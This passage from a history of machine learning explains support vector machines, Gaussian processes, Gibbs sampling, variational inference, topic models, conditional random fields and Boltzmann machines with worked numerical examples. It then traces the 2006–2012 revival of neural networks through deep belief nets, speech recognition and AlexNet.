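The strip has width 2/|**w**|, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. Finding those weights is a quadratic programming problem with a single minimum, so every run on the same data gives the same boundary.

Only the points on the edges of the strip, the *support vectors*, determine where the line goes. Retraining without an example that is not a support vector leaves the line unchanged, so the machine still classifies that example correctly. Only support vectors can cause mistakes in this test, so the expected error on new data is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The number of weights does not appear in this bound, which was striking to people who worried about overfitting.

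Classes in real data often overlap, so Cortes and Vapnik's main addition in 1995 was the *soft margin*, which lets some examples fall on the wrong side of the margin but penalizes them. The user sets the weight of the penalty with a constant, *C*.

A straight line still cannot compute exclusive-or. The remedy is to add coordinates. Write each input as −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, and replace the pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) with six numbers:

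1, √2*x*₁, √2*x*₂, √2*x*₁*x*₂, *x*₁², *x*₂²

The product *x*₁*x*₂ is −1 when the inputs differ and 1 when they agree, so a flat boundary in the six-dimensional space separates the two classes.

Writing out such coordinates soon becomes impossible, but SVM training and prediction use only the dot products between examples. A *kernel* function can compute a dot product in the larger space directly from the original inputs. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), multiplying the six coordinates pair by pair and adding gives 1 + 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 1. The kernel (**x** · **z** + 1)² gives the same result, (1 − 1 + 1)² = 1, with far less arithmetic. For an image of 256 pixels, a polynomial kernel of degree 7 corresponds to a space of about 10^16 coordinates, yet each evaluation takes one dot product and one seventh power. To classify a new image, the SVM uses the kernel to compare it with each support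 vector and adds up the weighted results.

Cortes and Vapnik tried this on a set of postal digits, with 7,300 examples for training and 2,000 for testing.

| Method | Error on postal digits (%) |
|---|---|
| Decision trees | 16 to 17 |
| SVM, straight boundary | 12.0 |
| Best two-layer neural network | 6.6 |
| LeNet1 | 5.1 |
| SVM, polynomial kernel of degree 2 to 7 | 4.2 to 4.7 |
| People | 2.5 |

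Raising the degree from 2 to 7 multiplied the number of coordinates by hundreds of billions but left the error almost unchanged, as the theory had predicted. The SVM beat LeNet1 by at most 18 digits in 2,000, after Cortes and Vapnik had used knowledge about handwriting to centre, straighten and smooth the images. On a larger set of 60,000 training digits, where they did no such preparation and had time to try only one kernel, the SVM had an error rate of 1.1 per cent. This matched LeNet4, whose designers had refined its architecture through a series of experiments.

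The SVM was appealing because it roughly matched the best neural networks of the day with little tailoring. Someone who had never built a classifier could choose a kernel and a value of *C* and get a respectable result that a colleague could reproduce exactly. But the features were fixed in advance. Cortes and Vapnik point out that Rosenblatt's perceptron also fed a fixed transformation of the input into a trainable output unit. The SVM returned to this 1962 design, with a much better way of setting the output weights and an efficient way of using an enormous number of features.

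Kernel methods spread quickly. *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (Glauner, Du and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a 2007 list of the ten most influential data-mining algorithms, which includes the SVM but no neural network.

### Infinitely wide networks

Some researchers wanted to keep neural networks but treat them probabilistically. A Bayesian neural network has a prior distribution over its weights, and it makes predictions by averaging over the weight settings that are plausible given the data. In the mid-1990s Radford Neal, a doctoral student of Hinton's at Toronto, studied what such a prior implies about the functions a network can compute, and how that changes as the network grows.

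Take a network with one layer of *H* hidden units. Its output is

f(*x*) = *b* + *v*₁h(*x*; *u*₁) + … + *v*_Hh(*x*; *u*_H)

where *u_j* stands for the weights into hidden unit *j* and *v_j* is the weight from that unit to the output. Draw the weights at random, giving each *v_j* a mean of zero and a variance of ω²/*H*, so that the total stays the same size as units are added. The output is then a sum of many small, independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, such a sum tends towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution as *H* grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs.

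A random function with this property is a *Gaussian process*. A mean and a covariance function describe it completely, and the covariance function gives the strength of the connection between the outputs at two inputs. For Neal's network, with a bias of variance σ², it is

C(*x*, *x′*) = σ² + ω² E[h(*x*; *u*) h(*x′*; *u*)]

where E is the average over random hidden weights *u*. The covariance function is a kernel, so the infinitely wide Bayesian network turned out to be a relative of the SVM.

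Neal had proved that a Bayesian neural network can converge to a Gaussian process as its hidden layer grows infinitely wide. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams then derived the covariance formula for two common types of hidden unit and remarked that it may be easier to compute with infinite networks than with finite ones. A finite Bayesian network needs lengthy random sampling over its weights, whereas a Gaussian process gives an exact answer with matrix algebra. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, a measurement with noise variance 0.25 gives the value 2 at one input, and the covariance with a nearby input is 0.8. The prediction at the nearby input has mean 0.8 × 2 / 1.25 = 1.28 and variance 1 − 0.8² / 1.25 ≈ 0.49. At a distant input with zero covariance, the prediction returns to mean 0 and variance 1. The method therefore gives less certain predictions where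 it has no data, which an SVM or an ordinary neural network of the time did not do.

With *n* examples, the same calculation inverts an *n*-by-*n* matrix. The work grows with *n*³, so ten times the data takes a thousand times the computation. In Williams's small experiments with a single input, networks usually needed hundreds of hidden units before the limit described them well, though sometimes ten were enough.

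Neural networks had attracted people because their hidden units could learn useful features of the data, whereas a Gaussian process with a standard kernel did little more than fit a smooth curve through the points. "Have we thrown the baby out with the bathwater?" the Cambridge physicist David MacKay asked in 1998, as Wilson and colleagues recall. In the limit of infinitely many hidden units, each unit contributes a vanishing share of the output, so training hardly changes any particular unit, and the units act as a fixed random collection of features. Neal knew this and suggested priors with heavier tails, under which a few units would keep large weights. Much later, in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Matthews, Rowland and colleagues extended Neal's theorem to networks with many layers. They also warned that a network in this regime has no hierarchy of learned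 features. They compared finite Bayesian networks with the matching Gaussian processes on six data sets and found close agreement on five, which suggests that little was lost by replacing networks that small and simple.

The SVM drew far more people away from neural networks than Gaussian processes did. Lawrence organised a meeting in Sheffield in 2005 at which the whole Gaussian-process community of NIPS, about 16 people, fitted in a small room, and he remembers a feeling there that other kernel methods were crowding them out. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) therefore overstates the reach of Neal's result when it credits it with triggering the move from neural networks to Gaussian processes. The result mattered more to the Bayesian minority, who could now tell themselves that they were giving up very little by switching.

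### Gibbs sampling

Meanwhile, researchers on graphical models were trying to get past the limit that Cooper had proved, and by the mid-1990s they had two general ways to approximate exact inference.

Gibbs sampling gives every unobserved variable an arbitrary starting value, then redraws one variable at a time from its distribution given the current values of all the others. Stuart and Donald Geman introduced the method in 1984 for restoring noisy images, and Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith brought it into mainstream statistics in 1990.

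In Pearl's burglar alarm example, John and Mary have both called, and the sampler starts with no burglary, no earthquake and a ringing alarm.

1. Redraw the burglary. "Yes" scores 0.001 × 0.94 = 0.00094 and "no" scores 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999, so the new value is "yes" with probability 0.485.
2. Redraw the earthquake. If the burglary came out "no", then "yes" scores 0.002 × 0.29 = 0.00058 and "no" scores 0.998 × 0.001 = 0.000998, so the new value is "yes" with probability 0.37.
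3. Redraw the alarm. If there is neither a burglary nor an earthquake, "ringing" scores 0.001 × 0.63 = 0.00063 and "silent" scores 0.999 × 0.0005 = 0.0005, so the new value is "ringing" with probability 0.56.

After many rounds, the share of rounds that contain a burglary approaches 0.284, the exact answer. Each step uses only the tables that mention the variable being redrawn, so no step adds up all the combinations. The exact calculation for the 30-by-30 image needs a table of two billion entries, but redrawing a point takes only the values of its four neighbours.

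The samples have the right distribution in the long run, but nobody can say in general how long that is. Suppose two yes-or-no variables agree 99.9 per cent of the time, and "both yes" is as likely as "both no". When they agree, each redraw has one chance in a thousand of changing a value. The sampler therefore moves between "both yes" and "both no" about once every thousand redraws, and a short run may never leave the state it started in. Williams had raised the same concern about sampling the weights of Bayesian neural networks.

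### Variational inference and the ELBO

*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimisation, by searching a simpler set of distributions for the one closest to the true posterior.

Write *x* for the data, *z* for the latent variables and q(*z*) for a candidate approximation. By the definition of conditional probability, p(*x*) = p(*x*, *z*) / p(*z* | *x*) for any value of *z*. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting log q(*z*), gives

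log p(*x*) = [log p(*x*, *z*) − log q(*z*)] + [log q(*z*) − log p(*z* | *x*)]

Now average both sides over values of *z* drawn from q. The left side does not contain *z*, so it stays as it is:

log p(*x*) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(*z* | *x*))

The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which measures how far q is from the true posterior p. It is the negative of the average of log(p/q) under q. Because log *t* is at most *t* − 1 for any positive *t*, that average is at most the average of p/q minus 1, which is at most zero, so the divergence is never negative. The first term is therefore at most log p(*x*), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. Statisticians call p(*x*) the *evidence*, which gives the first term its name, the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO.

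The equation is useful because the ELBO contains only q, which the user chose, and the model p(*x*, *z*). The other two terms cannot be computed, since the KL term contains the posterior and the evidence is the same intractable sum over explanations that prevents direct use of Bayes' rule. The evidence does not depend on q, so changing q to raise the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

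A single hidden bit is enough to check this. Let *z* be 0 or 1 with prior probability 0.5 each, and let the observed data have probability 0.8 if *z* = 1 and 0.2 if *z* = 0. The evidence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, with natural logarithm −0.693, and the true posterior probability that *z* = 1 is 0.8. If q gives each value probability 0.5, then

ELBO = 0.5 × log(0.4 / 0.5) + 0.5 × log(0.1 / 0.5) = −0.112 − 0.805 = −0.916

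KL = 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223

The two add up to −0.693, as they should. Other choices of q divide the same total differently:

| q(*z* = 1) | ELBO | Gap (KL) | log p(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.223 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.721 | 0.028 | −0.693 |
| 0.8 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 0.9 | −0.730 | 0.037 | −0.693 |

The ELBO peaks at the true posterior, and a program can find that peak without ever knowing the posterior.

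Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, also write the ELBO as the average of log p(*x* | *z*) under q, minus the divergence of q from the prior. The average is higher when q favours values of *z* that fit the data, and the divergence lowers the ELBO when q differs from the prior. In the first row of the table, q equals the prior, so the divergence is zero and the whole −0.916 comes from the average.

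With many latent variables the usual choice is the *mean-field* approximation, in which q treats every latent variable as independent of the others. A program updates the distribution of one variable at a time while holding the rest fixed, and each update raises the ELBO or leaves it unchanged. The independence assumption can make q a poor match for the posterior. For example, two bits might have a posterior in which they are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Any q that spreads each bit over both values gives some probability to "0 and 1", which has zero probability under the posterior, so the divergence is infinite. The best mean-field answer is to be certain of one pair, say both 0, which gives a divergence of 0.693. This is an extreme example of what Blei and colleagues describe as a general fault of variational inference, that it usually understates the posterior's uncertainty.

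They suggest sampling for a small, expensive data set where precision matters, and variational inference for something like a billion documents behind a search engine. Their history of variational inference also shows how much the rival families had in common. The first variational procedure, from 1987, was for a neural network, and Hinton helped devise another in 1993. The search for the approximating distribution q usually has local minima too, so switching from neural networks to mean-field methods did not generally avoid them.

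### Topics, labels and tables

With approximate inference available, researchers could write down a story of how the data might have come about and then run the story backwards. *Latent Dirichlet allocation*, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003, does this for collections of text. A *topic* is a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. A law topic gives high probability to "judge" and "appeal", a tennis topic to "serve" and "net". The model generates each document as follows:

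1. Draw the document's mixture of topics at random, for example 75 per cent law and 25 per cent tennis. The draw comes from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1.
2. For each word in the document, draw a topic from that mixture.
3. Draw the word itself from the topic's list of probabilities.

People don't write this way, but the recipe is useful in reverse. Given only the words, a program can infer the topics, the mixtures and the topic behind each word. Gibbs sampling does this by counting. Suppose the program is redrawing the topic of the word "court" in a document where it currently assigns 30 of the other words to law and 10 to tennis. Across the whole collection, "court" makes up 2 per cent of the words assigned to law and 3 per cent of those assigned to tennis. Law scores 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 and tennis scores 10 × 0.03 = 0.3, so the word goes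 to law with probability two-thirds. (The full formula adds small constants from the priors, so that a topic with a count of zero can still be drawn.) The program starts from random assignments and repeats this step for every word many times. Words that tend to occur together gradually gather in the same topics, without human labelling.

People can see at once whether the resulting lists make sense, which helped topic models spread to historians, political scientists and others with large archives. Changing the recipe gives a new model, and papers soon added authors, dates and links between documents. But the recipe makes crude assumptions. It ignores word order, and the user has to choose the number of topics beforehand.

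Other tasks need labels on a sequence, such as marking which words in a sentence are people's names. John Lafferty, Andrew McCallum and Fernando Pereira introduced the *conditional random field* for such tasks in 2001. Earlier models generated the words from the labels, which made it awkward to use overlapping clues such as a capital letter, a suffix and the previous word, because these are not independent. A conditional random field takes the words as given and assigns a probability only to the labels.

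Take the words "Ms May", where each can be a name or "other". A designer supplies clues and training supplies their weights. Suppose that labelling "Ms" as "other" earns 3 points. Labelling "May" as a name earns 1 point for its capital letter and 2 for following "Ms", while labelling it "other" earns 1.5 because it is usually a month. The four possible labellings score:

- other, other: 4.5
- other, name: 6
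- name, other: 1.5
- name, name: 3

The probability of a labelling is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to the score of every possible labelling. In this example, "other, name" gets 403 / 518, or 78 per cent. A full model also scores pairs of neighbouring labels, which links the labels in a chain. A sentence of 20 words with five possible labels per word has about 95 trillion labellings, but message passing along the chain computes the sum with a few hundred multiplications. Training has a single optimum, as in an SVM. Conditional random fields became a standard tool for tagging parts of speech and picking out names, including the names of genes in biology papers.

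*Bayesian nonparametrics* addressed the question of how many topics, clusters or groups to allow. Its best-known device is the *Chinese restaurant process*, which the probabilists Jim Pitman and Lester Dubins named in the early 1980s. Customers enter a restaurant with infinitely many tables, one after another. Each customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant, α. If α is 1 and three customers sit at one table and one at another, the fifth joins the large table with probability 3/5, and the small table or an empty one with probability 1/5 each.

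In the Chinese restaurant process, customers are data points and tables are clusters, so the number of clusters grows with the data. With the concentration parameter α set to 1, the expected number of tables is about 7.5 for a thousand customers and 14.4 for a million. The order in which customers arrive does not affect the probability of a grouping. If the first two of three customers sit together and the third sits alone, the probability is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If the second sits alone and the third joins the first, it is again 1 × 1/2 × 1/3. A Gibbs sampler can therefore treat any data point as the last to arrive and seat it again. In 2006 Yee Whye Teh, Jordan, Matthew Beal and Blei used a hierarchy of such processes to build a topic model that did not need the number of topics in advance. The user still chose α, or a prior for it, and the slow growth in the number of clusters is also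 an assumption.

### Signs of the peak

In 1998 Jordan published *Learning in Graphical Models*, a collection from a 1996 summer school in Sicily that covered Bayesian networks, Gibbs sampling, variational methods and Gaussian processes. Neal gave a tutorial on Bayesian methods at NIPS in 2004. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) became the standard textbook on its subject. In the foreword, the series editor, Thomas Dietterich, wrote that practical Bayesian methods were among the most active directions in machine learning. Forewords are partly promotional, but the claim would not have seemed odd at the time. In 2009 Koller and Nir Friedman published *Probabilistic Graphical Models*, which has more than 1,200 pages.

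Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, both from the Pathfinder project, moved to Microsoft in the early 1990s and built a group there around Bayesian methods. From the late 1990s the company opened research laboratories in Cambridge and Beijing, hired many of the field's leading researchers, and funded internships and studentships.

The Cambridge laboratory produced one of the best-known applications, TrueSkill, which Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel designed to match players on the Xbox Live gaming service. Each player's skill is a latent variable with a Gaussian distribution, initially with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. A player's performance in each game is their skill plus random noise, and the player with the better performance wins. The system observes only the result and uses approximate message passing to update the players' skill distributions. If two newcomers meet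 and draws are impossible, the winner's mean rises to about 29.2 and the loser's falls to about 20.8, while both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. Beating an established strong player raises the estimate more than beating a weak one. The method also extends to teams and to games with many players. The displayed rank was the mean minus three standard deviations, so newcomers started at zero.

TrueSkill suited graphical models unusually well because it had few observations per player, the uncertainty mattered, and the structure of a game was obvious. Much of the machine learning that earned money in the same years was simpler. Search engines, for instance, predicted ad clicks with logistic regression, roughly a one-layer neural network, because it was fast enough to retrain every day.

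### What the specialists already knew was wrong

The mathematics required for machine learning had become a burden. At a machine-learning conference in 2008, Bernhard Schölkopf, a leading researcher on kernel methods, remarked that the field needed much more of it than when he had started. Lawrence asked him whether that was keeping people out of the field.

Researchers spent much of their time working out inference for each new model. Mean-field updates have a simple formula only when the model uses *conjugate* priors, where the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior. A conjugate prior for the bias of a coin, for example, can be updated using only the counts of heads and tails. But *Nonparametric variational inference* (2012) notes that many models of interest, including logistic regression and the multilayer neural network, have no conjugate prior. Their users had to devise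 a special approximation, check it by hand and write the code. Adding a variable could mean starting again. BUGS, which David Spiegelhalter's group in Cambridge began in 1989, could build a Gibbs sampler from a description of the model. It worked well for statisticians with small data sets, but it was too slow for most of what machine-learning researchers wanted to do.

Speed remained a problem. Neal's NIPS tutorial *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning* (2004) listed computation as one of two big challenges. A Gibbs sampler for a topic model visits every word in the collection in each round, and standard variational inference makes a full pass through the documents before each update of the topics. *Stochastic Variational Inference* removed the need for that full pass only in 2012, by updating the topics after each small random batch of documents. Kernel methods also scaled poorly because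 they compare every example with every other. A set of 60,000 digits gives a table of 3.6 billion similarities, and doubling the data makes the table four times as large.

Neal's other challenge, choosing the prior, was part of the wider difficulty of designing a model's structure by hand. Someone had to decide that a document is a bag of words from a few topics, which clues might mark a name, and which variables influence which. This worked well for small problems with a knowledgeable expert, as Pathfinder had shown, but for images and speech nobody knew how to write down the right variables between the raw signal and the meaning. The SVM avoided the question by leaving it to the kernel. The benchmark study that included Cortes and Vapnik's digit classifier praised it because it used no knowledge of geometry and would have done as well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the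 same way. That property is useful in a general-purpose tool, but it also means that the classifier ignored which pixels were neighbours. Cortes and Vapnik themselves suggested that the next improvement would come from kernels with such knowledge built in by hand. Hinton, LeCun and a few others thought that a network should learn it instead, and in 2006 Hinton's group revived the idea with deep belief networks, which were themselves partly graphical models.

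## The return of neural networks, 2006 to 2012

The revival started as an attempt to fix graphical models. Hinton (2005) observed that if neurons are latent variables, the human visual system is a densely connected graphical model with billions of variables and thousands of billions of parameters. The algorithm he started from struggled to learn more than a few thousand parameters. He proposed stacking simple models and training them one at a time. In his NIPS tutorial *Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton (2007) promised to explain how to learn generative models from unlabelled data and how to learn better kernels for Gaussian processes. Much of this would have been familiar to the Bayesian researchers there.

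### Boltzmann machines

Each layer of the stack was a version of the *Boltzmann machine*, which Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had introduced in the 1980s. It is a network of on-off units in which each link has the same weight in both directions. In *Boltzmann Machines*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, Hinton (2024) defines the "goodness" of a configuration as the sum of the weights between all pairs of active units. A unit can also have a bias, which is added to the goodness whenever that unit is on. The machine gives each configuration a probability proportional to *e* raised to its goodness.

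A small example has two pixels and one hidden unit. Each pixel has a link of weight 2 to the hidden unit, which has a bias of −2. The middle columns of this table give *e* raised to the goodness, and the last column gives each row's sum divided by 13.52, the total for all eight configurations.

| Pixels | Hidden unit off | Hidden unit on | Probability of these pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| both off | 1 | 0.14 | 8% |
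| only the first on | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| only the second on | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| both on | 1 | 7.39 | 62% |

Without the hidden unit, each picture would have a probability of 25 per cent. The hidden unit now detects a pattern of two pixels that tend to be on together.

The total is the usual obstacle. With 784 pixels and 500 hidden units it has 2^1284 terms. Training can avoid computing it, because the slope of the log-probability with respect to a weight has a simple form:

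slope for *wᵢⱼ* = (how often *i* and *j* are on together when the pixels show training data) − (how often they are on together when the machine runs freely)

In the original Boltzmann machine, both averages require long runs of Gibbs sampling because the hidden units influence one another even when the pixels are fixed. Hinton said in his Nobel lecture that the machine was too slow, according to the University of Toronto article *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*.

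The *restricted Boltzmann machine* has no links between hidden units and none between pixels. Once the pixels are known, the hidden units are independent of one another, and each is on with probability

P(*hⱼ* = 1 | pixels) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*), where *x* is the unit's bias plus the weights from all the active pixels

The first average is now easy to compute. The second still needs a long run, and in 2002 Hinton proposed a short cut called *contrastive divergence*. For a training image in which only the first pixel is on, one update of the small machine goes like this:

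1. Compute the hidden unit's input, −2 + 2 = 0, which turns it on with probability 0.5. Suppose the random draw turns it on. The product of pixel and hidden unit is then 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second.
2. Reconstruct the pixels from the hidden unit. Each has an input of 2 and so a probability of 0.88.
3. Recompute the hidden unit from the reconstruction. Its input is −2 + 2 × 0.88 + 2 × 0.88 = 1.52, which gives a probability of 0.82. Both products are now 0.88 × 0.82 = 0.72.
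4. Change each weight by a small step times the difference between the two products. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises from 2 to 2.028 and the second falls to 1.928.

The second weight falls because the reconstruction turned on a pixel that was off in the image. This procedure leaves out part of the true slope, but it takes far less computation than running the machine until it settles.

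### Stacking them

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, used restricted Boltzmann machines to train networks with several hidden layers. The third author was the Yee Whye Teh who published the nonparametric topic model in the same year. The obstacle they describe is explaining away, the effect in Pearl's burglar alarm, which makes inference intractable in a dense directed network with many hidden layers. Their training method was:

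1. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine on the images.
2. Freeze its weights and use them to turn every image into a pattern of hidden units.
3. Treat those patterns as data and train a second machine on them.
4. Repeat for as many layers as desired.

The argument that an extra layer should help uses the ELBO, a lower bound on log p(*v*). The first machine defines a prior over hidden patterns, p(*h*), and a rule for generating pixels from a pattern, p(*v* | *h*). If q is the first machine's exact posterior over hidden patterns, the ELBO equals log p(*v*). Adding the second machine leaves q and p(*v* | *h*) unchanged and replaces p(*h*) with a prior that fits the patterns better. This raises the ELBO, so log p(*v*) must end up at least as high as it started. The proof assumes exact training, and Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee does not hold with contrastive divergence.

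The finished *deep belief network* is a hybrid. Its top two layers form a Boltzmann machine, and the links below them point downwards, as in a Bayesian network. The network for handwritten digits had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. Training took a few hours per layer and produced an error rate of 2.49 per cent. A slower stage then adjusted all the layers together and reduced the error to 1.25 per cent, after about a week of training in total.

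| Method, using no knowledge of which pixels are neighbours | Error on 10,000 test digits (%) |
|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 1.25 |
| Support vector machine | 1.4 |
| Best network trained by backpropagation alone | 1.51 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.8 |

The deep network's lead over the support vector machine was only 15 test digits, a difference that could be due to chance. Methods that used the geometry of images did better than any of these. LeCun's convolutional network LeNet5 had reached an error rate of 0.95 per cent, and a similar network trained with artificially distorted extra examples had reached 0.4 per cent. The deep network's result mattered mainly because many researchers had believed that such a deep, densely connected network could not be trained well. The network could also run in reverse, drawing sevens if the user fixed the label at "7" and let the top layers run.

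### The case for pretraining

Researchers soon found a more practical use for the stack. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describes how they could "jettison the whole probabilistic framework" after training. They used the weights in the opposite direction, from data to hidden units, then added an output layer and trained the whole network with ordinary backpropagation. The Boltzmann machines provided only the starting weights, and this first stage became known as *pretraining*.

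Supporters of pretraining expected two main benefits, the first of which was a better starting point for training. In a network with many layers, the gradients that backpropagation computes can be enormous in one layer and tiny in another unless the initial weights are scaled carefully. Pretraining was supposed to put the weights in a region where gradient descent could make rapid progress.

The other benefit was less overfitting. A label that picks one digit out of ten provides only about 3.3 bits of information to constrain the weights, while an image provides far more. A network trained first to model the images can therefore learn many more weights from the same number of examples, and it can also use unlabelled examples.

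An *autoencoder* is a network that reproduces its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. Deep autoencoders were very hard to train from random weights, but in 2006 Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov trained them successfully with pretraining. Dahl (2011), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for LVSR*, dates the renewed interest in deeper networks to that work.

### Speech recognition

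The new method had its first big practical success in speech recognition. Speech recognisers of the time used a *hidden Markov model*, a graphical model in which a chain of latent states, each representing a fragment of a speech sound, generates the audio. A second component scored how well each short slice of audio fitted each state. For decades this component had been a *Gaussian mixture model*, a weighted sum of bell curves. Researchers replaced the mixture model with a deep network and kept the hidden Markov model.

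Toronto researchers began in 2009 with TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences. The error rate on TIMIT is the percentage of speech sounds a system gets wrong. A six-layer network with random starting weights had an error rate of 23.4 per cent, and pretraining reduced it to 22.4. The best mixture system reached 21.7 at about the same time, using techniques from large commercial recognisers. An eight-layer pretrained network using less processed audio then reached 20.7.

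Real applications were a harder test because of their large vocabularies. The figures below are percentages of words wrong, or of sentences wrong for Bing.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Mixture model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Switchboard phone calls | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |
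| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0 | 12.3 |

Google's mixture model did worse than its neural network, despite training on far more speech. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported the most striking result, a one-third cut in errors on the public Switchboard test. A mixture system needed about 2,000 hours of training speech and several passes over each recording to reach an error rate of 18.6 per cent.

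The Switchboard experiments also show where the improvement came from. A network with one very wide hidden layer did worse than the mixture, with an error rate of 29.4 per cent. Adding the neighbouring slices of audio to its input cut the error rate to 25.7 per cent. A network with seven narrower layers and the same number of weights, about 45 million, reached 19.6 per cent. Better alignment of the training labels accounted for most of the remaining improvement of about one percentage point.

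Pretraining contributed less than one point of this improvement, and even less in networks with five or more hidden layers. Its other supposed advantage was that it could make use of speech without transcripts, which the Bing researchers tested by adding more speech to their 24 hours of training data. Using the extra speech only for pretraining, without transcripts, raised sentence accuracy from 69.6 to 69.8 per cent. Using the same amount with transcripts raised it to 71.7. In their review, the four groups concluded that training from random weights worked much better than people had thought, as long as there were plenty of labels and the starting weights were scaled correctly. They still recommended pretraining for languages with little transcribed speech.

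### AlexNet

Computer vision had no labelled data set of comparable size until ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built by collecting images from the web and paying people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. It grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. From 2010 an annual contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training images and 150,000 test images. The main measure was *top-5 error*, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

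Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students, entered the 2012 contest with him. Their network, now known as AlexNet, was a *convolutional network* of the kind LeCun had built at Bell Laboratories. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and applies the same weights at every position, so it can recognise an edge in one corner after learning it in another. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, and needs about 35,000 weights. If each of the layer's 290,400 units had its own weight for every input value, the layer would need about 44 billion weights.

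*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit was connected to every unit in the layer before. The network had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, with nearly all the weights in the last three layers. It was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, a chip designed for video games that does many simple calculations in parallel. Krizhevsky and his colleagues therefore put half of the units on each of two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and made about 90 passes through the images.

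AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained to classify the whole of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error of 18.2 per cent, which is a fairer measure of what one network could do. That was still eight points lower than the runner-up's error, which came from combining several classifiers based on hand-designed descriptions of small image patches.

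### The ingredients

Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the new parts of their architecture by importance and put the *rectified linear unit* first. This unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Most earlier networks used an S-shaped function such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 2, the slope of tanh is about 0.07. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so five tanh units in a row at that input shrink the error signal by a factor of more than half a million, before counting the weights. An active rectified unit has a slope of 1, so it passes the signal through unchanged. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a training error of 25 per cent six times faster than the same network with tanh. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large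 as theirs using the older units.

Overfitting was the next problem. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, so the 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, far fewer than the 60 million weights. The team enlarged the data by cutting random 224-by-224-pixel patches from 256-by-256 images and mirroring them, which gave 2,048 variants of each image. They also used *dropout*, which Hinton's group had just introduced. For each training image, dropout switches off each unit in a layer with probability one-half, so no unit can rely on a particular other unit being present. During testing, all the units are on and their outputs are halved, which roughly averages the predictions of a huge number of smaller networks. Dropout doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

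Depth also mattered. Removing any of the middle layers raised the error on the single best guess by about 2 percentage points, though each convolutional layer held at most 1 per cent of the weights. Several other refinements each reduced the error by about a point or less.

Krizhevsky's contest slides describe the system as "Entirely supervised", with random starting weights and no Boltzmann machines. The team had left out pretraining to keep the experiments simple, though they expected it to help. Pretraining soon became unnecessary for large labelled data sets. Rectified units and sensible starting weights dealt with the uneven slopes, and labels and dropout with most of the overfitting. In a May 2014 Reddit question session, collected in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, LeCun said that the recent successes in images and speech all used purely supervised backpropagation,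 thanks to bigger data sets and graphics processors. Pretraining still helped where labels were few, as in his laboratory's work on detecting pedestrians.

The method that had brought people back to neural networks was therefore out of mainstream use within about eight years. It had still been useful because it gave researchers a reason to try deep networks when few expected them to work. The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* says that researchers in the 1980s wrongly concluded that training a deep network from random weights was too difficult, when they actually lacked enough labelled data and computing power. This explanation is probably right for images and speech, though it is also what one would expect from people who had believed in neural networks throughout.

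### How computer vision received the result

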